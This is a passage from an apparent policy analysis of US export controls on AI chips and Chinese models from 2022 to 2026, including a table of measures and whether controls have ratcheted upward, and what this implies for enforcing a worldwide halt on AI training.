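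The government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears that people might use it for hacking and terrorism. It lifted the ban after Anthropic promised more safeguards. Anthropic itself had withheld a related model, Mythos, from the public. Alexander describes an informal system in which companies "voluntarily" delay a release until they can satisfy the government that it is safe.

Officials were still partly motivated by concern about China, since they suspected that people there could use American models to attack US infrastructure. But a ban on release also affects Americans, and anyone could use the models for hacking. To that extent, officials were using powers over foreign trade to regulate domestic safety, which is function creep even if the ban was wise. Many people would prefer a law that specifies the danger, sets a test and lets the company appeal. MacCarthy suggests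 independent testing against published standards, which would also apply to Chinese models.

Pressure is also growing to restrict models from China. When MacCarthy wrote in July 2026, two House committees were investigating the security risks of Chinese models, and the Defense Department and other agencies had already banned the models from government systems. Some state attorneys general wanted Congress to ban them from all government devices. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggested several forms a presidential order might take, including limits on federal purchasing and a ban confined to critical infrastructure and high-risk uses.

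The chip controls did not need to expand to include bans on Chinese models in government systems. Such bans keep no chips out of China, and the controls work equally well without them. The bans come from the same rivalry but address a separate worry about what foreign software might do inside American systems. They are also fairly narrow, since private companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash can keep using Chinese models. A general ban would be a much larger step. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models.

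### Has control ratcheted upward?

The main steps in US controls on AI chips from 2022 to 2026 were a mix of tightening and loosening. Morrison Foerster's lawyers come closer to describing steady tightening when they write that BIS has progressively expanded its controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

| Measure | Time in force | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips and equipment for China | Since October 2022 | Starting point |
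| Density limit, licences for 43 countries | Since November 2023 | Required growth |
| Fast memory for AI chips | Since December 2024 | Required growth |
| Worldwide licences and model weights | Never enforced | Growth, then retreat |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Six weeks in late 2025 | Required growth, then retreat for a trade deal |
| H200 sales for a share of revenue | Since January 2026 | Retreat and function creep |
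| Tiers by size of purchase | Withdrawn as a draft | Partly function creep |
| Remote access, five more countries | Since November 2026 | Required growth |

The US loosened some of its controls after 2023. Two of the expansions never took effect and a third lasted six weeks. The total processing performance (TPP) at which a chip for China faces near-certain refusal rose from 4,800 to 21,000. Chipmakers, allies and the Chinese government each pushed back with some success.

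The ratchet reading is stronger for the means of control. BIS can now demand far more information about buyers than it had in 2022, including who their customers are and how well they guard their buildings. It kept its worldwide authority over foreign-made AI chips when it repealed the Diffusion Rule. Even when the government loosened controls, it relied on its power to refuse exports, since it could not otherwise have charged for permission. This resembles Volokh's cost-lowering slope, in which a system built for one purpose makes it easier to pursue others. It is harder to say whether the licences caused the revenue deal, because a president who wanted money from Nvidia might have found another way to get it.

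None of the measures includes a condition for lifting it. The restriction on subsidiaries is suspended until a set date, after which it resumes. Without a test for success, each administration has decided for itself what the controls are for.

The United States designed these controls to stay ahead of China, so they are a poor guide to how governments would enforce a halt for everyone. The United States hosts most of the world's AI computing power, and BIS never asked American companies to use less of it. Chinese companies had no reason to think the rules were fair and strong reasons to evade them, which may have led to more workarounds than a mutual agreement would. But under a mutual agreement, the United States would have to restrict its own strongest companies, which have already helped to defeat milder rules.

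Reversing the controls also carried little risk. If Chinese companies receive 750,000 H200s, the American lead may shrink somewhat, but a later president can stop the sales. Under a worldwide halt, the same decision could be fatal, because that many chips could complete a training run as large as any so far in about eight days.
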